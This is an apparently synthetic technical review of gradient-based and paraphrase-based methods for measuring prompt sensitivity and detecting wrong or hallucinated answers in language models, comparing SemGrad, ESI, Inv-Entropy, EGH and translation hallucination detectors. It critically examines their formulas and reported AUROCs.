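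In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradients were larger in the early layers than in the later ones, while the distance between prompts rose from nearly 0 to about 70. The product of the two tended to rise through the network. The gradients and distances may change partly because the vectors tend to get longer as each layer adds to them. Lengthening the vectors increases distances and shrinks gradients, as rescaling the embeddings did in the toy model. Rescaling doesn't affect the product, so the product is more meaningful than either factor alone.

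The scale also complicates Liu and Chu's comparison with an image classifier, which moved images of the same class closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to equal length before measuring distances, but the formula for language models uses raw differences.

For a given pair of prompts, the true change in log-probability is the same whichever layer we use to estimate it, so a rising product doesn't mean that the answer becomes less stable in later layers. The bound is also loose because it assumes that the hidden state moves in the direction that changes the log-probability most, and a paraphrase may move it in a direction that changes it much less.

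They checked the bound against behaviour using an existing index called PromptSensiScore. For each question, the index is the share of template pairs for which the model is right with one template and wrong with the other. If a model answers correctly with 9 of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the question scores 0.41. If it answers wrongly with all 12, the score is 0. Within each model family, the bound averaged over the layers was positively correlated with this index. This is evidence that the bound is related to prompt sensitivity, but each family has only two or three models, and a correlation between models doesn't show which individual questions are sensitive. It also doesn't show how much the gradient contributed, because the bound also depends on distance.

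### Which factor does the work?

Liu and Chu also set the distance to zero at one layer by copying the hidden state from one wording into the model's run on another. Without this copying, switching the wording changed the log-probability of the correct answer by 2.49 on average in the largest Qwen1.5 model, which multiplies or divides the probability by about 12. The average change fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 (a factor of about 2) three quarters of the way through.

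The distance therefore matters, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the outputs. The later layers receive only the hidden states of all the tokens, so copying every state would have made the two outputs identical. The remaining difference presumably came from the positions that kept their original states, which the formulas leave out by treating the state as a single vector. The same omission affects the bound, because a distance measured at one position doesn't include changes that reach the answer from other positions.

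In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. A typing error that a reader hardly notices can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. For a given original prompt, the gradient norm is the same for every rewording, so the bound differs between a typo and a paraphrase only because they move the hidden states by different distances.

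The bound can even rank targets in the wrong order. When the target was a random digit instead of one of the answer options, the bound was higher but the actual change in log-probability was much smaller. This is probably because the models gave these digits little probability, and the gradient of the log-probability doesn't saturate as the probability approaches 0.

Finally, Liu and Chu used a regression to compare how much the template and the question contributed to differences in the next token's logit. The template explained more of the variation than the question in every model except the two smaller GPT-2 models, although only the question should determine the answer. But raw logits can all rise or fall together without affecting any probability, so some of the template's influence may not change the model's output.

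### When the model reasons before answering

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives a small change in the prompt more opportunities to grow or fade. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treated each reasoning step as a function of the prompt and the previous step's hidden state. If the prompt's embedding changes by $\delta$, the difference $\varepsilon_k$ between the two hidden states after step $k$ satisfies

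$$\lVert \varepsilon_k \rVert \le \gamma\, \lVert \varepsilon_{k-1} \rVert + C\, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

$\gamma$ bounds how much of the previous difference carries over to the next step, and $C$ bounds how much the changed prompt adds at each step. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the bound on the difference approaches $C \lVert \delta \rVert / (1-\gamma)$ as the chain gets longer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps lower the upper bound on the difference between the two chains but never bring it to zero. Their assumptions don't imply that more steps lower the bound. Both chains start from the same hidden state, so the difference after the first step is at most $C \lVert \delta \rVert$, which is below the value the bound approaches as steps are added. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $C = 1$ and a change of 0.1, the bounds after the first three steps are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, rising towards 0.2. The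 actual difference could also reach zero even though the bound never does.

Their experiments did find that answers varied less across rewordings when the models reasoned for longer. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of difficult questions, using between 11 and 29 versions of the prompt for each set. As they increased the number of requested reasoning steps from 1 to 16, the variation fell at first and then levelled off. This result is useful evidence about how the models behave, but the formula doesn't explain it.

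They also estimated $\gamma$ by treating the inequality as an equation, and got values from 0.014 to 0.896. At the lower value, the final limit is almost the same as after one step, and at the higher value it is nearly ten times as large. Even this range depends on small changes having gradual effects, but the model has to choose a token at each step. If two words have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny change in the prompt can make the model write the other word, which may change the rest of the reasoning.

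An input gradient misses this effect because we normally hold the written reasoning fixed when we differentiate the final answer's probability. The gradient can be very small even if a slight rewording would lead the model to write different reasoning and reach a different answer.

### What can the norm predict without the size of the change?

For a small change, the exact straight-line estimate is

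$$\Delta \approx \lVert g \rVert_2 \times \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \times \cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $\delta$ is the change in the vectors, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The norm supplies only the first factor. Suppose prompt A has a gradient norm of 2 and a rewording moves it by 1, while prompt B has a norm of 0.5 and a rewording moves it by 8. If the cosine is 0.1 in both cases, the estimated changes are 0.2 and 0.4, so the prompt with the smaller gradient changes more.

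The distance between versions of a prompt also isn't enough by itself to predict how much the answers vary. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the two, but most of the distances were below 0.1, and the answers in that range went from very stable to very unstable. The distances came from four models with different embedding spaces, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between models.

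The gradient norm is most likely to rank prompts by stability when the model, the target and the kind of rewording are all the same, because distances and angles then vary little. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Liu and Chu tested this directly. An experiment could test it by making the same kind of edit to many prompts, such as replacing one word with a synonym, and checking whether, among prompts with equal output probability, the output changed more for those with larger gradient norms.

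A single forward pass on the new prompt gives the actual effect of one particular rewording, so there is no need to predict it. The gradient is more useful when there are too many possible rewordings to try. In that case, it is better to keep the gradient's direction and estimate the effect of each swap separately than to reduce the gradient to a norm.

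## Does a large gradient predict a wrong answer?

Stability is a useful sign of confidence only if stable answers are more often right. We can test this by computing a gradient score for many answers and seeing whether the wrong ones tend to have higher scores.

### Single images

In 2018, Novak and colleagues tested whether large gradients predict wrong answers in image classifiers. For each of four image collections, they took five networks that had fitted their training images almost perfectly. They plotted the norm of the class-probability gradients for 1,000 test images against the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true class. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

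Their own algebra explains both findings. They assumed that the gradient of each logit has about the same size for every image, and treated the gradients of different logits as perpendicular. The norm then depends only on the class probabilities:

$$\text{norm}^2 \approx M \sum_i p_i^2 \Big[ (1-p_i)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} p_j^2 \Big]$$

where $M$ is the average squared size of a logit's gradient. If a network with ten classes splits its probability evenly between two of them, the norm is $0.5\sqrt{M}$. If it gives one class 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, the norm is $0.011\sqrt{M}$, about 44 times smaller. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, so a confident error gets the same tiny norm as a confident correct answer.

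In a network trained on small colour photographs, the measured gradients of the true class's probability stayed close to the curve this assumption predicts. The probabilities therefore already contained most of the information about errors that the norm provided.

Another of their experiments suggests that the gradient can reflect how familiar an input is. They moved the input of a digit classifier along an ellipse that passed through three training images. The gradient norm dropped sharply near each image, but stayed level along random ellipses far from real digits. They also counted how often the network switched from one linear piece to another along the path, and this count fell near the training images too. Saturation of the softmax could explain the drop in the norm, but not the drop in the count, which doesn't involve the softmax.

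### Choosing where to differentiate

SemGrad, the method from *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty*, makes a similar test possible for language models that answer in free text. It uses a *semantic preservation score* (SPS) to find hidden states that represent the meaning of the question.

The procedure starts with a set of questions and has another language model write five paraphrases of each. All the wordings then go through the model under study. For every layer, and for each of the last ten input tokens, we record the hidden state and compute two averages. $S_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine similarity between the states for different wordings of the same question, and $S_{\text{across}}$ is the average between different questions. The score is the difference:

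$$\text{SPS} = S_{\text{within}} - S_{\text{across}}$$

If the two averages in an early layer are 0.95 and 0.94, the SPS is 0.01, so the state hardly separates one question from another. If the averages in a later layer are 0.90 and 0.40, the SPS is 0.50, and paraphrases are much closer together than unrelated questions.

In each of the three models tested, one token position had the highest average SPS on all three datasets. In Mistral-Nemo it was the last token of the user's question. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 it was a formatting marker that the chat software inserts after the question to open the next turn. The marker has no meaning of its own, but attention lets it collect information from the whole question.

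At that position, the high-scoring layers were next to each other in the upper half of the model. The highest-scoring layer varied between models and datasets, so SemGrad uses every layer from just above the middle to the second-last. In the Llama model, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, SemGrad differentiates with respect to 15 vectors, or 61,440 numbers.

All of these vectors belong to one chosen position, so SemGrad measures only the influence that passes through it. Information about the question can also reach the answer's tokens through other positions.

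### An entropy weight in the score

Let $h$ stand for the chosen hidden states joined into one long vector with $|h|$ entries. The score is

$$S_{\text{SemGrad}} = \frac{1}{|h|} \Big\lVert \nabla_h \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t \log p_t \Big\rVert_1$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th answer token and $\omega_t$ is the entropy of the model's distribution at that step. Dividing by $|h|$ turns the L1 norm into the average absolute derivative. The entropies act as fixed weights, so the backward pass does not differentiate them. Their purpose is to reduce the influence of filler words, which a model usually predicts with low entropy.

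But entropy is already a measure of uncertainty from the forward pass, so it raises the score of an unsure answer whatever the gradient is. The log-probability gradient also contains the factor $1-p_t$. Suppose an answer is one token with one rival. At $p = 0.6$, the entropy is 0.673 and $1-p$ is 0.4, so their product is 0.269. At $p = 0.99$, they are 0.056 and 0.01, so their product is 0.00056. The first answer scores about 480 times as high as the second, even if their log-odds gradients are identical.

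The SemGrad paper says the score doesn't depend on how sharply peaked the model's output distribution is. The formula doesn't support this, and a good AUROC for SemGrad could come partly from the entropies and probabilities.

The paper also introduces *ParaGrad*, which uses the same weighted sum but differentiates it with respect to the model's output matrix. One of the baselines, a version of ExGrad adapted to language models, uses these parameter gradients without the entropy weights, so comparing the two gives an idea of how much the entropy weights matter. Adding the weights raised the average AUROC from 0.739 to 0.756 over all the tests, and from 0.64 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

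*HybridGrad* combines the two new scores:

$$S_{\text{HybridGrad}} = (1-e^{-\bar\omega})\, S_{\text{SemGrad}} + e^{-\bar\omega}\, S_{\text{ParaGrad}}$$

where $\bar\omega$ is the average entropy per answer token. With an average entropy of 0.1, ParaGrad gets a weight of 0.90, and with an average entropy of 1 it gets 0.37. The idea is to rely on parameter gradients when the distribution is sharp, and on SemGrad when several answers may be acceptable. The two scores have different natural scales, though, so a weight of 0.90 does not mean that ParaGrad supplies 90 percent of the result.

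### Three models and three sets of questions

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion). The models answered 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, 11,313 questions from TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, always choosing the most probable next token. BEM, a model trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent, classified each answer as correct or incorrect.

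The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models. The first row is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, $-\log P$. SAR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, samples five more answers and gives more weight to the tokens and sentences that carry the most meaning.

| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.750 | 0.838 | 0.605 | 0.731 |
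| SAR | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| ParaGrad | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.670 | 0.756 |
| SemGrad | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.703 | 0.758 |
| HybridGrad | 0.753 | 0.839 | 0.705 | 0.766 |

Wrong answers tended to have larger gradients, since every gradient score was well above 0.5 on every dataset. SemGrad did slightly worse than the negative log-likelihood on SciQ and TriviaQA. Its overall average was higher only because it did better by almost 0.10 on TruthfulQA.

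SemGrad's average lead over SAR is only 0.004, too small to matter. The lead on TruthfulQA is more convincing because SemGrad beat SAR with all three models, by 0.011, 0.037 and 0.050. With 817 questions, the standard error of a single AUROC is roughly 0.02, so the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance.

The paper's explanation is that many TruthfulQA questions have several acceptable answers, such as "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" This fits the argument about paraphrases, but TruthfulQA differs from the other two datasets in other ways. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and its answers are longer than those in SciQ, which alone can distort the negative log-likelihood. A length-normalised entropy based on ten sampled answers scored 0.648 on TruthfulQA, better than 0.605. The matched questions that Goloburda and colleagues built would allow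 a cleaner test.

The comparison with the negative log-likelihood also favours SemGrad because only SemGrad uses entropy weights. We could apply the same weights to the token log-probabilities without extra computation. If this weighted likelihood did as well as SemGrad on TruthfulQA, the backward pass would be unnecessary.

In the paper's tests, SemGrad did only negligibly better with the L1 norm than with the L2 norm. The distinction between worst-case changes and random noise therefore seems to matter little for predicting errors, at least with these hidden states. Removing the entropy weights consistently made the score worse, as did replacing the chosen token with the last token of the input. The ranking of the methods was very similar when another language model, rather than BEM, judged the Llama model's answers.

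The Llama model took about 0.21 seconds to answer a SciQ question on one data-centre graphics card. SemGrad added 0.25 seconds, HybridGrad 0.28 and SAR 0.36. On TruthfulQA, SemGrad added 0.20 seconds and SAR 0.55. SemGrad could be faster, since the software computed gradients for every input position even though the score uses only one. It still takes far longer than the negative log-likelihood, which requires almost no computation beyond generating the answer.

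These results are for short answers. According to the paper, the many correct or uninformative tokens in a long answer would probably dilute the gradient signal, so the paper suggests splitting the text into separate claims first.

### What does this imply for input embeddings?

For the Llama and Qwen models, the SemGrad experiments also computed the score separately for the hidden state at each layer and each of the last five input tokens, then compared the score's AUROC with that state's SPS. The score predicted errors better at states with a higher SPS. It predicted them less well in early layers, where the SPS was near zero.

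This is a reason for caution about the sensitivity score, which is computed by differentiating with respect to the vectors that enter the first layer. The word "bank" enters the model as the same vector in "bank account" and "river bank", and its two meanings are only distinguished in later layers. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues studied texts on six scientific topics in 11 models and found that the topics were easier to separate with a flat boundary in deeper layers. Being able to separate topics is a weaker property than placing paraphrases close together, but the trend is the same.

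However, the SPS results don't directly apply to the sensitivity score. In the Llama model, the formatting marker's input embedding is identical for every question, so both similarities are 1 and the SPS is exactly zero. In the first few layers, the marker's vector may have a low SPS only because it doesn't yet contain much information from the question. The sensitivity score is a sum over the embeddings of all the question's tokens, which together contain all the information the model has about the question. Testing one position at a time is weak evidence of how well that sum predicts errors.

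The relation between SPS and AUROC is also only a correlation. Deeper states have a higher SPS, but there are fewer layers between them and the output, which might itself make their gradients less noisy. Comparing states in the same layer that differ in SPS could separate the two explanations.

The paper's tables give no AUROC for gradients with respect to the input embeddings, so we can't tell from them whether the sensitivity score falls short of SemGrad, or by how much. Sible and Chiang used input gradients to look for errors, but only in translations, where the source sentence largely determines the output. Settling the question for question answering would require computing both scores on the same answers, with the same target and weights, and changing only which vectors the gradients are taken with respect to.

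### Asking the question again in other words

If stability under rewording is what matters, we can also reword the question and measure the change. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ESI*, did this before SemGrad, which borrows its basic premise. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate an answer to the original question.
2. Make several variants of the question that keep its meaning.
3. Put the same answer after each variant and run the model once over the whole text. This gives new probability distributions for every answer token without generating anything.
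4. At each token, measure the distance between the old and new distributions. Weight the distances by entropy, as SemGrad does with log-probabilities, and average them.

They use the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common:

$$D(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \big( \sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i} \big)^2}$$

If a rewording changes the probabilities of two candidate tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.18. If it changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12, the distance is 0.02.

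One method of making the variants has a large language model write five paraphrases of the question. The other makes ten copies of the question and deletes a character near the end of some of the longer words in each copy. With either method, two automatic judges found that more than 90 percent of the variants kept the question's meaning.

Unlike a gradient norm, ESI takes the size and direction of real changes in wording into account. It does not escape saturation, though. With two candidate tokens, a small shift $\Delta z$ in their logit difference produces a distance of about

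$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{8}}\; |\Delta z|$$

The square root makes saturation milder than in the sensitivity score. The same shift gives a distance about 5 times smaller at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$, whereas the probability gradient is 25 times smaller. But the entropy weight reduces the confident answer's score by a further factor of about 12.

Li and colleagues compared ESI with six other methods on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question datasets. With paraphrases, ESI had a higher average AUROC than SAR in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average lead was 0.014 on SciQ and 0.019 on TriviaQA, but about 0.035 on AmbigQA and TruthfulQA, where several answers can be correct. The lead was similar, at 0.033, on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied text. Li and colleagues did not compare ESI with the plain negative log-likelihood, which was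 about as good as SAR on SciQ and TriviaQA in the SemGrad tests.

The advantage disappeared when they replaced a word in the question with its antonym, since a good model should then change its answer.

Both studies tested the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo model on three of the same datasets, chose answers greedily and judged them with BEM, which allows a rough comparison of their results. SAR appears twice in the table because each study ran it separately.

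| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAR, in the ESI study | 0.771 | 0.849 | 0.684 |
| SAR, in the SemGrad study | 0.766 | 0.852 | 0.686 |
| ESI with paraphrases | 0.772 | 0.853 | 0.710 |
| ESI with deleted characters | 0.775 | 0.840 | 0.718 |
| SemGrad | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.723 |
| HybridGrad | 0.769 | 0.841 | 0.727 |

The two studies seem comparable because their SAR results differ by less than 0.01. ESI with paraphrases did better than SemGrad by 0.017 on SciQ and 0.029 on TriviaQA, while SemGrad did better by 0.013 on TruthfulQA. For this model, taking gradients had no clear advantage over rewording the question.

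Deleting characters may also be faster. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this version of ESI took between a fifth and a third of the time that SAR took. In its own study, SemGrad took between a third and two thirds of SAR's time. ESI needs more runs of the model, but each is a forward pass over a short text, and they can run in parallel. Two or three variants were enough to outperform the other methods. Paraphrasing takes longer because a capable language model has to write the paraphrases, and Li and colleagues left paraphrases out of their timings.

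ESI does not need the model's weights. It worked satisfactorily with only the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step, so it could run on a closed model if the service returns these probabilities for an answer that the user supplies.

The ESI results also show that errors can be harder to detect in a larger model. On TriviaQA, ESI with paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.852 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.806 for the 70-billion-parameter one. SAR fell further, from 0.844 to 0.763. The largest model in the SemGrad experiments had 12 billion parameters, so we don't know whether gradient scores would detect errors better or worse than these methods in a much larger model.

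### A large gradient in the right direction

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, derived a result that helps explain why a gradient norm can mislead where rewording does not. They compare a model $\hat f$ with the true function $f^*$, both of which turn an input vector into a single number. Near a given input, some directions leave $f^*$ unchanged, just as a paraphrase leaves the right answer unchanged. If we take random steps in only those directions, with standard deviation $s$, the variance of the model's output is approximately

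$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f) \approx s^2\, \lVert \nabla \hat f \rVert_2^2\, \sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient of the model and the gradient of the true function.

Suppose model A's gradient has an L2 norm of 5 and points in the same direction as the true gradient. The sine is 0, so the output doesn't vary under these steps. Model B's gradient has a norm of 1 but is perpendicular to the true gradient. The sine is 1, and its output varies with a standard deviation of $s$. Model A looks five times as uncertain when judged by the norm, even though only model B's output changes in response to something it should ignore.

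A steep slope between "Australia" and "Austria" would count as uncertainty under the gradient norm. Using the formula directly would require the true gradient, which nobody has, but paraphrases give us steps in roughly the right directions.

The formula is also limited because it compares slopes, not values. If $\hat f$ equals $f^*$ plus a nonzero constant, the two gradients are identical and the variance is zero, although the model is wrong everywhere. The model would look as certain as the one that answers "Sydney" under every paraphrase.

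The method that Song and colleagues built on this idea needs only the text of the answers. They had ChatGPT write nine paraphrases of each question and sampled several answers to each of the ten wordings. A separate model then measured how similar the questions were to each other, and how similar the answers were. They turned each set of similarities into a table of probabilities for a random walk, in which a step to a more similar item is more likely. One step through the answers followed by one step through the questions gives $P(x_i \mid y_j)$, the probability of ending at question $i$ after starting at answer $j$. The score, called Inv-Entropy, is

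$$H = -\sum_i P(x_i \mid y_i) \log P(x_i \mid y_i)$$

averaged over repeated random draws from the sampled answers.

Suppose the walk through the questions stays where it is with probability 0.2 and moves to each of the other nine wordings with equal probability. If all ten answers are the same, every $P(x_i \mid y_i)$ is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the answers have nothing in common, every $P(x_i \mid y_i)$ is 0.2 and the score rises to 3.22, as it should.

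But if the similarity model rates all ten wordings as similar to each other as to themselves, every probability is 0.1 and the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are. The method can therefore detect unstable answers only if the wordings differ noticeably. This may be one reason the AUROC improved when the researchers replaced the paraphrases with more varied rewordings, made by repeatedly swapping, deleting and recombining parts of the question.

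With paraphrases and GPT-3.5-Turbo, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five datasets tested. It scored 0.788 on TriviaQA and 0.740 on SciQ, compared with 0.734 and 0.726 for the best competing methods from earlier work. These two leads are not decisive, because the reported uncertainties were around 0.05. The lead was much larger on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where the scores were 0.780 and 0.648. One competing method scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on every dataset, so far below 0.5 that reversing its sign would have made it useful. This raises some doubt about how well the baselines were set up.

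The main drawback of Inv-Entropy is that it takes more computation than ESI, because it has to generate several new answers to each of ten wordings, while ESI reuses one answer. Sampling only one answer per wording reduces the computation, but the AUROC on MMLU then fell from 0.780 to 0.604. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) also combines paraphrased questions with groups of answers that share a meaning, to detect fluent but false answers. Such methods make sense when a service returns only text. When token probabilities are available, ESI measures stability under rewording with much less computation.

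## When does a small gradient go with a wrong answer?

Suppose a translation model ignores the German sentence and writes a fluent English sentence about something else. Changing the German words would not change the output, so the gradient with respect to their embeddings is zero and the sensitivity score is as low as it can be. Because a low score is usually taken as a sign of reliability, this would count as the model's most reliable translation. A wrong answer can also have a small gradient when a model has firmly learned a falsehood, or when a classifier is given an image unlike any in its training data.

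### Translations detached from the source

Translation researchers call such output a *detached hallucination*, meaning that a large part of it is unrelated to the source. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about a marvellous view that is translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful".

They tested whether low dependence on the source reveals these errors. Their measure, ALTI+, splits each prediction into contributions from the source words and from the words already written, without using gradients. They averaged the source's share over the whole translation. The test set held 3,415 German-to-English translations that other detectors had flagged as suspicious, and annotators judged 323 of them to be hallucinations.

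A low source share detected fully detached translations, the worst errors, with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.935 for the average log-probability of the tokens. Across all hallucinations, including partly detached and repetitive ones, it was only slightly better, at 0.849 compared with 0.830.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They took English sentences that a model translated well into Chinese, then misspelled or capitalised some words, or inserted a random token at the start. In 2,200 cases the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. For example, the translation of a sentence about elections became a notice about who may delete comments.

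They measured contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the output and passes shares of the prediction back through the layers. At each generation step, the shares of the source words and of the words already written add up to 1. The source's share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinated translations than in the good ones. It should have been lower if hallucinating models neglect the source.

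The hallucinations did differ from good translations in two other ways. The contributions came from fewer source words, mostly near the start of the sentence, and they stayed nearly the same from one output word to the next. In a good translation, the model moves through the source as it writes. Suppose three source words contribute 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 to one output word, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 to the next. The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0.29. If the contributions instead stay at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the similarity is 1.

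Xu and colleagues trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on these patterns and tested it on hallucinations that occurred without tampering. Its AUROC was 0.914 for German to English and 0.965 for English to Chinese. Without the measure of how static the contributions were, the AUROC fell to 0.766 and 0.800. The classifier hardly uses the source's total share, because its inputs describe only how that share is spread over the source words.

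The two studies may disagree partly because of how the hallucinations arose. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), which introduced ALTI+, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the beginning of the translation instead of the source, and the model largely ignored the source. Altering the source may have the opposite effect, since a strange source token can trigger the hallucination. The test sets also differ. The model's own probability had an AUROC of 0.935 for Dale and colleagues' fully detached translations but only 0.377 for Xu and colleagues' German-to-English ones.

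Neither measure is a gradient. If the gradients for the source and for the words already written both fell to a tenth of their size, the source's share of the total would stay the same, but its sensitivity score would also fall to a tenth. These studies suggest a pattern to look for, but they don't show that the sensitivity score would detect it. Looking for static contributions with gradients would take one backward pass per output word, because Sible and Chiang's target, the probability of the whole translation, combines all the output words and hides the pattern.

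The evidence also comes from small models trained only to translate. According to earlier work quoted in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), large language models hallucinate differently when they translate, mostly by writing in the wrong language, adding text or not translating at all. A model that adds a paragraph after a good translation may still depend heavily on the source.

### Answers that should come from a document

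The same question arises when a model summarises a document or answers from retrieved passages. Here a hallucination is a sentence that the supplied text doesn't support, even if it happens to be true. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scored each sentence $y$ by how much the context $c$ raises its log-probability per token:

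$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{P_{\text{with } c}(y)}{P_{\text{without } c}(y)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and both probabilities take the earlier sentences of the answer as given.

A sentence that averages −0.5 per token with the document and −2.0 without it has a gap of 1.5. A sentence that averages −1.2 with the document and −1.3 without it has a gap of only 0.1, so the detector flags it.

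On RAGTruth, a set of summaries and answers with human labels, a small gap identified unsupported sentences with an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on which of six models computed the probabilities. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is given the context, reached 0.597 to 0.666, so low dependence identified unsupported sentences better than low probability did. A 14-billion-parameter model that judged each sentence directly did better than both, at 0.853.

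On RAGBench, a set of short answers to factual questions, the gap reached only 0.603. Bouke's explanation is that a model can often give such answers from memory, so removing the document makes little difference even when it supports the answer. RAGBench also has the longest documents, and the experiment cut off about a quarter of them, which may account for some of the drop.

Removing a document is a much larger change than the ones a gradient describes, and with saturation it can have a large effect even when the gradient is tiny. In the toy model with tenfold weights, the total sensitivity score is only 0.0016, but setting both embeddings to zero lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.5. Likewise, a sentence that is well supported by the document can have a probability close to 1 and a tiny gradient, although it would be very unlikely without the document. A sentence that ignores the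 document can have the same low sensitivity score.

### A classifier trained on gradients and hidden states

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong*, did use gradients. They count text as hallucinated if it is unrelated to the input or to the facts, and they assume that a model draws less on the question when it hallucinates. Their method, EGH, runs the model on the answer $A$ twice, once after the question $Q$ and once with nothing before it. It then adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions for each answer token:

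$$D(Q, A) = \sum_i D_{KL}\big( P(A_i \mid Q) \,\|\, P(A_i \mid \varnothing) \big)$$

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Under the assumption above, a small $D$ is a warning.

Hu and colleagues thought that a single number discards too much, so they expanded $D$ around the empty question:

$$D(Q, A) \approx D(\varnothing, A) + \nabla D(\varnothing, A) \cdot \big( [Q, A] - [\varnothing, A] \big)$$

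The expansion suggests two features, the gradient $\nabla D$ and the change in the model's internal vectors when the question is included. EGH takes these vectors from the last hidden layer. It adds the two features with weights of 0.2 for the gradient and 0.8 for the vector difference, averages over the answer tokens, and passes the result to a small trained network.

The expansion is a weak justification for these features. $D$ is zero when the question is empty and is never negative, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is zero. The first-order term, which supplies both features, therefore vanishes, and the first term that matters is the second-order one, which Hu and colleagues leave out. EGH computes a nonzero gradient because it uses the divergence between the two actual runs.

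That gradient may not need a backward pass either. If the last hidden state feeds directly into the output matrix, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the state in the empty run is

$$\sum_j \big( p_j^{\varnothing} - p_j^{Q} \big)\, w_j$$

for each answer token, where $p_j^{\varnothing}$ and $p_j^{Q}$ are the probabilities of token $j$ without and with the question, and $w_j$ is that token's row in the output matrix. The two forward passes already supply everything in this formula.

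HaluEval, the main benchmark, has three tasks that pair each question with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, plus a general set of labelled ChatGPT responses. The table gives the percentage that each method classified correctly. SAPLMA is an earlier classifier trained on hidden states alone.

| Method | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking ChatGPT | 63.0 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 86.0 |
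| SAPLMA | 95.3 | 73.6 | 93.7 | 79.2 |
| EGH | 97.2 | 77.1 | 95.1 | 83.0 |

The general result is worse than it looks because only 815 of the 5,000 responses contain hallucinations. A detector that never flagged a response would be right 83.7 percent of the time.

The high scores on questions and summaries are weak evidence of how much an answer depends on the input. When Hu and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the KL divergence and a similar measure, its accuracy was 67.7 percent on questions and 63.0 percent on summaries. The average divergence was smaller for hallucinated answers, as they had assumed, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The network in EGH must therefore use other information in the vectors. It trained on a tenth of the same benchmark, so that information could include ChatGPT's style of writing false answers.

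The gradient also adds little to the vector difference. On the dialogue task, the classifier was 74.2 percent accurate with the gradient alone, 76.5 percent with the vector difference alone and 77.4 percent with both. Because the classifier receives a signed vector and can learn any rule from it, its accuracy doesn't show whether hallucinated answers have smaller gradients.

Hu and colleagues concede that EGH does not detect answers that contradict known facts very well. This is expected, because a model's answer can depend closely on the question and still be wrong if the model has learned the wrong answer.

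### Errors that stay put

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call such an error a *stubborn hallucination*. By their definition, the answer is factually wrong, but the output barely changes when we add noise $\epsilon$ to the input embeddings:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon} \Big[ D_{KL}\big( P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x + \epsilon) \big) \Big] \le \delta$$

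The noise comes from a ball of radius $\rho$, and $\delta$ is a small threshold. For small noise, we can rewrite the left side in terms of input gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon} [D_{KL}] \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2(N+2)} \sum_i p_i\, \lVert \nabla_x \log p_i \rVert_2^2$$

where $N$ is the number of values in the embeddings and $i$ runs over the possible outputs. A stubborn hallucination is therefore, almost by definition, a wrong answer with a small input gradient. Facts that the model knows well also meet the condition, so a small gradient can't separate the two.

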